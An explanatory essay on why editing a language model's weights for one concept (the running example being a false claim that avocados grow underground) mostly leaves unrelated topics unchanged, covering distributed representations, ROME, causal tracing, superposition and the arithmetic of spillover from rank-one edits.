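# Why changing what a language model knows about one topic usually leaves other topics alone, and when it does not

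## What does it mean to change what a model associates with avocados?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, stores what it has learned from its training text in a very large set of numbers. Anyone with access to those numbers can change them so that the model answers differently on some topic. Very often its answers on other topics stay almost the same, although the same numbers produce all of them. The usual explanation is decades older than today's models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued that a small network of "neuron-like" units can hold each thing as a pattern across many units, and that a change made for one pattern mostly cancels out for an unrelated one.

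Suppose someone wants a model to say that avocados grow underground (they grow on trees) but still answer questions about tax law and Norse myth as before. A *concept-localised change* is a change to a model's weights meant to alter what it says about only one concept. *Spillover* is any change in the model's outputs on topics outside the target. *Locality* is the degree to which those outputs stay the same; papers on editing models also call it specificity.

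### From text to an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In their example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the full list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. To write a sentence, the program repeatedly draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution. A model's associations with avocados are therefore the probabilities it assigns in text about them, such as those of "on" (as in "on trees") and "underground" after "Avocados grow".

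Training sets a model's weights, which stay fixed while the model answers. Current models have from under a billion to many trillions of weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the text it is given, and they last only until the answer is finished. Hinton and colleagues write that in this kind of network, patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere". The model uses its weights to re-create the avocado pattern when the word appears again.

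Nearly all current models are transformers, whose parts Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of the same textbook. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, which goes up through a stack of blocks (12 in a small model, 96 or more in a large one). Every block adds two vectors to it. One comes from an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from an MLP layer, which works on that one position alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$ as

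$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

with $a$ for the attention layer's contribution and $m$ for the MLP layer's. This running total is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

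The MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linearity $\sigma$ between them, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero:

$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector from the stream, rescaled. The first matrix turns it into a longer vector, typically four times as long, and the second turns that back into a vector of the stream's size. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a memory, where the input vector is the *key* and the output vector is the *value*. After the last layer, the model scores its final vector against one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

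That scoring uses the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine:

$$a\cdot b=\sum_i a_i b_i,\qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The dot product and the cosine both measure *overlap*. Multiplying a matrix by a vector means taking the dot product of the vector with each row of the matrix, so what a layer picks up from the stream depends on how much the stream's vector overlaps with those rows.

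### Three ways to move avocados underground

The most familiar way is more training. Someone collects or generates text in which avocados grow underground and runs the same kind of procedure that made the model in the first place: the model predicts each token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right one likelier. The measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With "underground" at 0.001 the loss is about 6.9; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. The gradient of the loss records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves all the weights a small distance the other way,

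$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nobody decides which weights should hold the avocado fact. Researchers do sometimes narrow the choice. In the fine-tuning that Meng and colleagues ran for comparison with their own method, only one layer could change, and one variant also capped how far any single weight could move.

Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single matrix, the $W_{proj}$ of one MLP layer midway up the model. Their example moves the Space Needle to Paris. To make the model complete "Avocados grow" with "underground", we would first run it on fifty short random openings, each followed by the word "avocados", and average the keys at the word's last token. We would then search for a value vector that produces the new completion when the layer returns it at that token. The search also penalises any shift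 in how the model continues a phrase like "Avocados are a", so that the model still treats avocados as the same kind of thing. Finally, a short formula gives the change that makes the matrix return the new value for the avocado key while altering its outputs for other keys as little as possible.

A person can also pick the weights by hand, for example by finding a few MLP units that become active on avocado text and rescaling their outgoing weights. Meng and colleagues include among earlier editing approaches a method by Dai and colleagues (2022) that starts from an interpretation of the network. The result of a hand edit depends on which units are chosen. If the avocado pattern is spread across thousands of units, changing five will barely change what the model associates with avocados and may affect every other topic that involves those five.

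### What ought to change, and what ought not to

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026), a paper on a newer editing method, gives the criteria now in use. The model should produce the new fact on the original request (efficacy), also produce it for equivalent wordings (generalisation), and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged (locality).

Efficacy and generalisation both concern the *edited fact*, which can be worded in many ways, but the two scores can differ widely. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, with a cap on how far any single weight could move. The model got 92.3% of the edited statements right but only 47.2% of their paraphrases, so in many cases it had learned a particular sentence rather than the fact.

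*Related facts* ought to change because the edited fact implies something about them. If avocados grow underground, then guacamole is made from something farmers dig up, and they don't need ladders to harvest it. Li and colleagues list failure to update implied facts among the known faults of current editing methods.

*Unrelated facts* should stay the same. Inheritance tax and Odin's ravens clearly have nothing to do with avocados, but many facts about avocados should also stay the same when the edit changes where they grow. Their flesh, for example, is green wherever they grow. In Li and colleagues' example, an edit to a person's birthplace should not change the model's answer about their employer.

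A test can miss one of these targets. Each of the 10,000 records in the fine-tuning comparison holds a statement, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact, so the comparison doesn't test related topics such as guacamole. Tests of locality can also miss small changes. Li and colleagues check whether the edited model writes exactly what it wrote before on prompts outside the edit's scope. A drop in probability from 0.44 to 0.40 on such a prompt is also spillover, but it may not change the written answer.

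### Why spillover looks likely

Unlike an ordinary database, a transformer has no separate avocado entry that can be rewritten without changing the others. Jurafsky and Martin note that an MLP layer applies the same weights at every token position, so each word of a question about inheritance tax also passes through the matrices that were edited to change what the model associates with avocados. Whatever the edited layer adds to the residual stream is available to all later layers.

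The residual stream also has too few dimensions for the outputs of all the MLP units to be at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLP units in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

### The argument that other topics should be safe

Put in terms of language models, the argument from distributed representations has four premises, the last of which leans on the others:

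1. A concept is a pattern over many units and weights.
2. Learning something about the concept changes the weights along that pattern.
3. Unrelated concepts use nearly orthogonal patterns.
4. So the change nearly cancels for unrelated concepts.

Suppose four units have activities (1, 1, −1, −1) for avocados, (1, −1, 1, −1) for tax law and (1, 1, −1, 1) for guacamole. A single output is the sum of the four activities, each multiplied by its own weight. To raise the output for avocados, learning moves each weight by 0.1 in the direction of the avocado activity, a change of (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). This raises the output for avocados by 0.4 and the output for guacamole by 0.2. The output for tax law uses all four changed weights but stays the same, because the changes contribute +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which sum to zero.

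Hinton and colleagues call the effect on avocados a "conspiracy effect". Very many weights each change very slightly, and because all the changes help the intended pattern, their effects add up. For an unrelated pattern, some of the changes help and some hinder.

Premise 2 is close to a fact of calculus, at least for one layer at a time. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit it leads out of, so training on avocado text doesn't change the outgoing weights of a unit that is inactive on that text. Premises 1 and 3 are claims about trained models that only measurement can settle. Premise 4 follows strictly only in a case like the toy one, with a single linear layer, whereas real models have dozens of layers with non-linearities in between. The "nearly" in premise 3 also means that each change has a small effect on other topics, and these effects might add up over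 many changes.

In premise 3, "unrelated" has to mean what it would mean to someone who has never looked at the weights. If we called two concepts unrelated whenever their patterns didn't overlap, the premise would be true by definition, and we couldn't use the argument to predict anything.

Overlap between patterns is also useful. Hinton and colleagues point out that perfectly orthogonal patterns would prevent all interference, but would also prevent generalisation. For example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do, and a network makes the same inference automatically if its patterns for the two animals are similar. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the liking for onions moves from the part of the pattern that all apes share to the part that distinguishes chimpanzees.

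The mechanism that might carry a change about avocados to guacamole would also carry it to mangoes, which presumably share much of the avocado's pattern but should still be associated with trees. Overlap depends on how similar two topics are, and nothing in the four premises makes that match whether a fact about one implies a fact about the other.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

In the 1986 chapter, "distributed" means both that each thing takes many units to represent and that each unit helps represent many things. Van Gelder separated these two claims in 1991, as LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts. A representation is extended if it uses many units, and two representations are superposed if they use the same units or weights.

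A network can survive the loss of a few units because its knowledge is extended, meaning spread over many weights. But extension doesn't determine whether changing one concept will affect another. A model could use a thousand weights for avocados and a different thousand for tax law, and then both concepts would be extended but changing one would not affect the other. The risk of spillover comes from concepts sharing weights, which premise 3 addresses.

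Researchers who study the internals of language models now use "superposition" more narrowly, to mean storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) contrasts superposition with composition, in which a network represents a green square by combining a feature for green with a feature for square. Avocados and guacamole could overlap by composition because they share properties. Avocados and tax law share almost none, so they would overlap only because the model has to fit both into the same limited number of dimensions.

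Patterns can overlap to different degrees. Even Hinton and colleagues assumed separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with each pattern spread out only within its module.

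## Where in the weights is a concept such as avocado held?

According to Premise 1, a concept is a pattern over many units and weights. We can check this for a transformer by following the word "avocado" through the model, from the first matrix to the last, and seeing which weights relate specifically to it.

### The token's own rows

Each token in a language model's vocabulary has a row in two matrices. Its row in the input embedding matrix is the vector that starts the residual stream at that token. The model computes the token's score from its final vector and the token's row in the output matrix, also called the unembedding. If any weights belong to avocado alone, they are the two rows for "avocado" in a model whose tokenizer keeps the word whole. Another tokenizer may split it into pieces such as "av", "oc" and "ado", and the rows for "av" may also serve words like "avid".

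Training treats the two rows differently. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, derived the gradients for an older type of network, but the first and last steps of a transformer have the same form. An input row gets a gradient only when its token is in the text. A model could train on avocado text for a week without changing the input row for "Odin", as long as the word never appeared.

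Output rows get a gradient at every position. Let $h$ be the model's final vector at some position and $p_j$ the probability it gives to token $j$. Let $y_j$ be 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. Then the gradient of the loss for the output row $u_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = (p_j - y_j)\,h$$

Suppose the training text reads "Avocados grow underground", and the model gave "underground" a probability of 0.001 and "on" a probability of 0.6. A step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the row for "underground" by $0.999\,\eta h$ and the row for "on" by $-0.6\,\eta h$. If "Odin" had a probability of one in ten million, its row moves by $-10^{-7}\,\eta h$. Every row moves at least slightly, because the softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

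What matters for locality is how these moves change the scores in some other sentence, whose final vector is $h'$. The score of token $j$ there changes by

$$-\eta\,(p_j - y_j)\; h\cdot h'$$

"Odin" is doubly safe in a sentence about Norse myth. Its probability after "Avocados grow" was tiny, and the two final vectors may barely overlap. "Underground" has only the second protection. Its score will rise in any sentence whose final vector resembles the one after "Avocados grow", and "Mangoes grow" presumably has one. So in the output matrix the spillover to worry about is mostly in the words that the new text teaches, turning up in similar contexts. (This holds for plain gradient steps. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny gradient can produce a bigger move than the formula suggests.)

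Some models use the same matrix for input and output, which is called tying. Each row then gets the sum of the two gradients, as Press and Wolf showed and as *AF-Muon* (2026), a paper on a newer optimiser, sets out for current models. Training a tied model on avocado text therefore also moves the input vector for "Odin", if only slightly. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion weights as tied, and Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models as untied. It also compares tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After a linear alignment, the tied rows had a mean cosine of 0.719 with the untied model's output rows but only 0.525 with its input rows, because output gradients are much larger early in training. A tied row for "avocado" therefore mostly reflects when the model should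 write the word, and editing that row to change how the model interprets the word will also change when the model writes it.

### From pieces to a word

The row for "ado" can hardly contain much about fruit. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for where a model combines a word's tokens into one vector. They took the vector at a word's last token in Llama 2 7B, put it into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word twice, and checked whether the model wrote the original word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, it did so for 64% of words that the tokenizer splits. For 22.6% of the split words, no layer's vector worked, so the model may never combine the tokens of some words into a single vector.

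Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified which parts of the same model join the pieces of a word. They took words that are normally one token, split them artificially and compared the result with the intact word. The split "po" + "or" ends up with nearly the same vector as "poor", but "err" + "or" doesn't end up close to "error". They then copied the output of the second attention layer, at the last piece, from successful runs like "poor" into failed runs like "error" that end in the same piece. This closed 53% of the gap between the failed run's vector and the vector of the intact successful word. For pairs that share their first piece instead, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the MLP layer in the same block closed 53%. So attention brings over a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP layer combines it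 with the last piece. Attention and MLP layers played these same roles in all twelve models studied, within roughly the first third of the layers.

These weights help process many words besides "avocado". Three attention heads (parts of an attention layer that work side by side) carried most of the signal across thousands of pairs of unrelated words. Altering those heads to change the model's concept of avocado would also change how it processes a large part of its vocabulary. At this stage, the vector of activations at the word's last token is what is specific to avocado.

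### MLP layers as memories

That vector then passes through the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a typical transformer, leaving aside the embeddings. What they do with it was largely unknown until Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each unit works as a small memory. The unit's incoming weights $k_i$ detect a pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights $v_i$ push the prediction towards whatever tends to follow that pattern. Leaving out a constant term, the layer's output is the sum

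$$m = \sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\; v_i$$

Geva and colleagues call $k_i$ the key and $v_i$ the value. Each such pair belongs to a single unit, unlike the keys and values of Meng and colleagues.

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on 160 units sampled from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each unit, they collected the 25 sentence openings that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of the openings. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. Units in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". Units in the higher layers responded more to meaning, and one responded to text about television shows.

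The evidence on the output side is weaker. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of units had outgoing weights that most favoured the token that followed the unit's strongest example, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Each layer also combines the output of many units. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single unit. A question about avocados would therefore activate hundreds of units per layer, most of which must also be active on plenty of other text.

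Later work has kept part of this account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the units almost as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. But Busigin and Pinter argue against a literal lookup, at least for the step that joins pieces into words. When they gradually raised the crucial MLP output from zero to its normal strength, the match with the intact word improved smoothly, from a cosine of 0.78 to 0.95. A lookup that either finds its entry or doesn't should have produced a jump.

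### Tracing a fact through the layers

Geva and colleagues worked with whatever text a unit responded to. Meng and colleagues started from the other end, with a particular fact, and asked which activations the model needs in order to state it. They called the method *causal tracing*. For "Avocados grow on" it would go like this:

1. Run the model normally and save all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors for "avocados", so that "trees" becomes less likely.
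3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token, and see how much of the lost probability returns.

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. This was surprising because the subject often ends well before the model has to give its answer. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention contributions. When they held the MLP layers at that token in their noisy state, restoring the vector at the lowest layers no longer helped.

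"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesizes that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a vector that identifies the subject and add remembered facts about it to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies what is needed to the end of the sentence. On this view, the vector for avocados would pick up "grows on trees" in the middle layers, before the model has read the word "grow". The paper also conjectures that any one of those middle layers could hold any fact.

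### What "stored" can mean

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing the fact should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already knew. They traced each fact to measure how much each layer mattered, used ROME to replace the fact at various layers, and checked whether the edit worked better at layers where the tracing effect was stronger.

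The tracing result did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and with different goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average. That left plenty to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, and that was on an artificial task built to resemble tracing as closely as possible. The ROME results alone are weaker evidence, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. Nearly all the variation could therefore lie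 between that layer and the rest, leaving little for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues suggest this happens because an edit can override what other layers contribute. Suppose tracing shows that "trees" depends mainly on layers 16 to 20. An edit at layer 6 can still make the model answer "underground", with the weights in layers 16 to 20 unchanged, if the vector it adds to the stream outweighs whatever those later layers add. Hase and colleagues didn't test this directly, and they found it a little puzzling, since the order of a transformer's layers matters.

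"The fact is stored at layer 17" could mean that the model's activations carry the fact there when it answers, or that layer 17 is the best place to change the answer, and the first doesn't imply the second. Spillover depends on which other topics use the edited weights, which may not be the weights that produced the old answer. An edit to what the model knows about avocados could therefore change its answers about tax law, even if the two topics have been traced to different layers.

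### How unrelated features come to share neurons

Some MLP units, or neurons, stand for nearly one thing, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Geva and colleagues' students found an average of 3.6 patterns per unit, which already suggested this.

In a popular explanation, a model represents *features*, meaning properties of the text, as directions in its activations. If the text has features with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and each feature has its own direction $W_i$, the activation vector is roughly $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. An avocado might then be represented as a sum of directions for fruit, green, food and so on. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions must use directions that overlap a little, which is called *superposition*.

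Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this in a very small network. They gave it $n$ made-up features. Each is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze them into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover the originals:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

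ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $b$ is a list of constants that the network also learns, and each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared error $(x_i - x'_i)^2$, with more weight on features the experimenters marked as important.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five, first by putting them in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions and then, at higher sparsity, by using more complicated arrangements.

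Sparsity matters because two features can share a dimension if they are rarely active together. In the smallest case, there are two equally important features, avocado and tax law, and a single dimension. The network can give the whole dimension to avocado and always output the average value for tax law, or it can share the dimension, with avocado as $+1$ and tax law as $-1$. Suppose they share it. If only avocado is active, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$. The network decodes this as 0.8 for avocado and −0.8 for tax law, and the ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so both answers are right. Sharing fails only when both are active. With avocado at 0.8 and tax law at 0.5, $h$ is 0.3, and the network returns 0.3 for avocado and 0 for tax law.

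If each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, independently of the other, the expected errors are

$$\text{shared: } \frac{p^2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{avocado only: } \frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}$$

When both features are always active ($p = 1$), sharing produces four times as much error as not sharing. Sharing produces less error when $p$ is below $4/7$, and at $p = 0.05$ its error is about one nineteenth as large.

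The $p^2$ is the chance that both features are active at once. Avocados and tax law appear together even less often than independent features would, so sharing a dimension does even less harm. This is a problem for premise 3, because in this tiny network the features that can share a dimension with the least harm are unrelated ones, and their directions end up with a cosine of −1, as far from orthogonal as possible. Suppose a later weight multiplies $h$, and someone raises that weight by 0.1 to change an output for avocados. The same output for tax law then falls by 0.1, unless something in between filters out the change.

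With more dimensions, features can be arranged to overlap less. Elhage and colleagues found that five equally sparse features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. If avocado lies along the first axis, the five features have the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 on that axis. If the axis were a neuron, it would respond positively to three unrelated features and negatively to two. These values are also the overlaps between each feature's direction and avocado's. When only avocado is active, the other four features therefore get unwanted readings, called *interference*. The ReLU removes the two negative readings, and the network learns a slightly negative $b$ that trims the two readings of 0.31.

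Real MLP layers apply a non-linearity to each unit separately, which makes features more likely to align with single units. But when there are more features than units, some units have to represent several features.

Elhage and colleagues thought the neat shapes might be partly peculiar to their toy model, and said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for enormous numbers of directions that are nearly at right angles, so a large model doesn't have to represent avocados and tax law as opposite ends of one line, and researchers have to measure how it actually arranges them.

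### Splitting the weights into parts

Features describe activations, whereas an edit changes weights. A newer line of research tries to divide the weights into parts that do separate jobs. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), these parts should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to do this for a whole language model, except for its embeddings. The model was small, with four layers and 67 million weights. They split each matrix into rank-one pieces $UV^{\top}$, where $V$ is the direction the piece reads from and $U$ is the direction it writes to. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate features that are in superposition. During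 training, an adversary searches for the combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would do the most damage, which makes the method less likely to label a piece unneeded when the model relies on it.

The result was about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed an average of 205, or 2.1%, at any one token. This supports premise 1, since even one token takes many pieces, and suggests that most of the weights contribute very little to any given topic.

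The 98% still have some effect on the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with just the pieces marked as needed, it predicted text only about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. When they let the adversary search for longer than it had during training, it found combinations of "unneeded" pieces whose removal wrecked the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried editing one piece in the third MLP layer, which was active where the text was partway through an emoticon, for instance just after a colon. They changed its output so that the model would finish the emoticon with "o". This worked, but it also had some effect on other text. For comparison, they trained small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) to do the same thing while penalising changes elsewhere. With 947 examples, the adapters did better than the hand edit both near the emoticons and on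 text in general. With 10 examples, they did better near the emoticons but worse in general. They say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it. It's therefore probably close to a best case, and a concept such as avocado may not have a piece like that.

It is also unclear how well the method works on bigger models. A matrix can be split in many ways, and Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone don't determine which split is right. Their own method ties each piece to a feature that it reads or writes. They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion weights. In one test, a language model had to pick, from five texts, the only one on which a piece was not active. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it picked correctly 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time,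 no better than chance, with pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

Another approach is to prevent the model from spreading things out across its weights. In late 2025 Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then cut each model down to the smallest part that could still do a given simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well, and the one for quotation marks had just nine connections. So training can make a transformer confine a simple task to a few weights. But such models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues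 think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

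## Why can one matrix change its answer for avocados and keep its other answers?

According to premise 4, a change made for avocados nearly cancels out for tax law, although both topics use the changed weights. We can check this for a single matrix with one line of algebra.

Let $W$ be the second matrix of one MLP layer, $k$ the key it receives at the word "avocados" and $k'$ the key at some other word. A *rank-one edit* adds to $W$ the product of an output vector $u$ and an input vector, here $k$:

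$$W \rightarrow W + u\,k^{\top}$$

The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ changes by $u_i k_j$, so the edit can change nearly every weight in the matrix. For the other key, the matrix now returns

$$(W + u\,k^{\top})\,k' = Wk' + u\,(k\cdot k')$$

If the two keys are orthogonal, $k\cdot k'$ is zero and the matrix returns the same output as before. The later layers then get the same input, so their output can't change either, however non-linear they are.

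To make the matrix return a new value $v_*$ for avocados, we set $u = (v_* - Wk)/(k\cdot k)$. The output for the other key then moves by

$$(v_* - Wk)\;\frac{k\cdot k'}{k\cdot k}$$

The vector in front is the change we wanted for avocados. Every other key gets the same change multiplied by a single number, which is its cosine with the avocado key if the two keys have equal length. In the earlier example with four units, guacamole got half of the avocado change because its cosine with avocado was 0.5. For tax law, the matrix returns its old output plus a small change towards "underground", or away from it if the cosine is negative.

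A question about tax law has a key at every token, and each key overlaps with the avocado key to its own degree. A question about import duties on avocados contains the avocado key itself, so the change applies in full.

### Training makes the same kind of change

Nobody chooses $u$ in ordinary training, but a plain gradient step on a matrix has the same form. If the matrix returns $y = Wk$ and the loss is $L$, the chain rule gives

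$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,k_j$$

A step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore adds $u\,k^{\top}$ to the matrix, where $u = -\eta\,\partial L/\partial y$. The earlier formula for the output matrix, in which a score changes in proportion to $h\cdot h'$, is a special case.

The step adds one such product for each token in the training sentence. Training on "Avocados grow underground" therefore changes what the matrix returns for the keys at both "avocados" and "grow". The key at "grow" is probably much like the one at "grow" in "Mangoes grow", so the matrix's output there may change too. ROME avoids this by writing only at the last token of the subject.

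Over many steps the products add up. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem by Irie and colleagues, who showed that a linear layer after $N$ steps of gradient descent is its starting matrix plus a sum of such products. For a new key it returns

$$W_0k' + \sum_{n=1}^{N} e_n\,(k_n\cdot k')$$

where $k_n$ is the input at step $n$ and $e_n$ the error signal there, with the learning rate folded in. The layer responds to any input by adding up all its past errors, each weighted by how much the old input overlaps with the new one. In this sense it never loses anything it was trained on, though later terms can drown out earlier ones. The result is exact for plain gradient descent on one layer. In a whole network, the layers below change during training too, so the avocado key of step 1 is not quite the avocado key of step 1,000.

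### Where the idea comes from

Two papers from 1972 proposed building memories out of exactly these sums. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of a key $q$ and a data vector $x$ by adding up their products in one matrix $M$, scaled by a constant $c$. Multiplying the matrix by one of the keys gives

$$M q_r = c\,\|q_r\|^2\, x_r \;+\; c\sum_{p\neq r} x_p\,(q_p\cdot q_r)$$

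The first term is the data stored with the key. Kohonen called the second term crosstalk, and it is zero if all the keys are orthogonal.

Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at the same rule by modeling the brain, assuming that each synapse changes by the product of the activities on its two sides. Anderson also calculated that if each neuron receives $M$ connections and the network stores $K$ unrelated associations, the noise from crosstalk has $K/M$ times the power of the recalled pattern. A bigger network can therefore store more associations before the noise matters.

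Kohonen and Anderson described memories filled using this rule from the start. A language model's MLP matrix is instead learned through ordinary training. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that it acts as the same kind of memory, and tested this by editing it. Editing papers still use this approach. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses rank-one edits to correct faulty behaviour in neural networks.

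### Why unrelated keys might hardly overlap

A model surely has more topics than its keys have dimensions, so the keys can't all be exactly orthogonal. But if unrelated keys point in effectively random directions, they will be close to orthogonal.

To see why, take a random vector $k'$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions and turn the coordinate system so that the avocado key points along the first axis. The cosine between the two is then just the first coordinate of $k'$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square is $1/d$ on average. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

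$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

and it is as likely to be negative as positive. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, worked out how the angles between many random vectors are distributed, which makes precise what they call the "folklore" that such vectors are nearly always close to orthogonal.

Keys in GPT-2 Medium have $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, so the typical cosine between unrelated keys is $1/64$, or about 0.016. Suppose all keys have the same length and we edit the matrix to store the false fact that avocados grow underground. The output for a typical unrelated key, such as one for inheritance tax, changes by 1.6% as much as the output for avocados. If the key for guacamole has a cosine of 0.6 with the key for avocado, its output changes by 60% as much.

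Large accidental overlaps are rare. Among a million random keys, the one that overlaps most with avocado's key would typically have a cosine with it of only about 0.08. Anderson made a similar calculation for a network that recognises stored patterns. The chance that a random pattern falls within 45° of a stored one roughly halves with every two neurons added.

All of this assumes that training gives unrelated topics directions that behave like random ones, but there is no obvious reason why this would be exactly true.

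### Many edits

One edit at 1.6% is probably harmless, but companies that want to keep a model up to date may have thousands of facts to change. Suppose we make $n$ edits to random keys, each changing its own output by a vector of the same length. The key for inheritance tax gets about 1.6% of each change, sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes with a minus sign. Such contributions partly cancel, and it is their squares that add up. After $n$ edits, the total typically has the size

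$$\sqrt{n}\times\frac{1}{64}$$

relative to one edit. That is 16% after 100 edits and 49% after 1,000. After 4,096 edits, the accumulated spillover on inheritance tax is as large as the change that a single edit makes to its own target. This agrees with Anderson's formula, in which noise and signal have equal power when the number of associations equals the number of connections.

In other papers, the damage grows faster. Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition* (2025), write the spillover after $n$ edits as a sum with one term per edit, and state that it accumulates linearly if the keys are not orthogonal. Guo, in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), also adds the terms linearly. Using $d = 4{,}096$ and an average edit size of 0.87, Guo calculates that Llama 2 7B can take about 13 edits before the disturbance passes a tolerance of 0.1.

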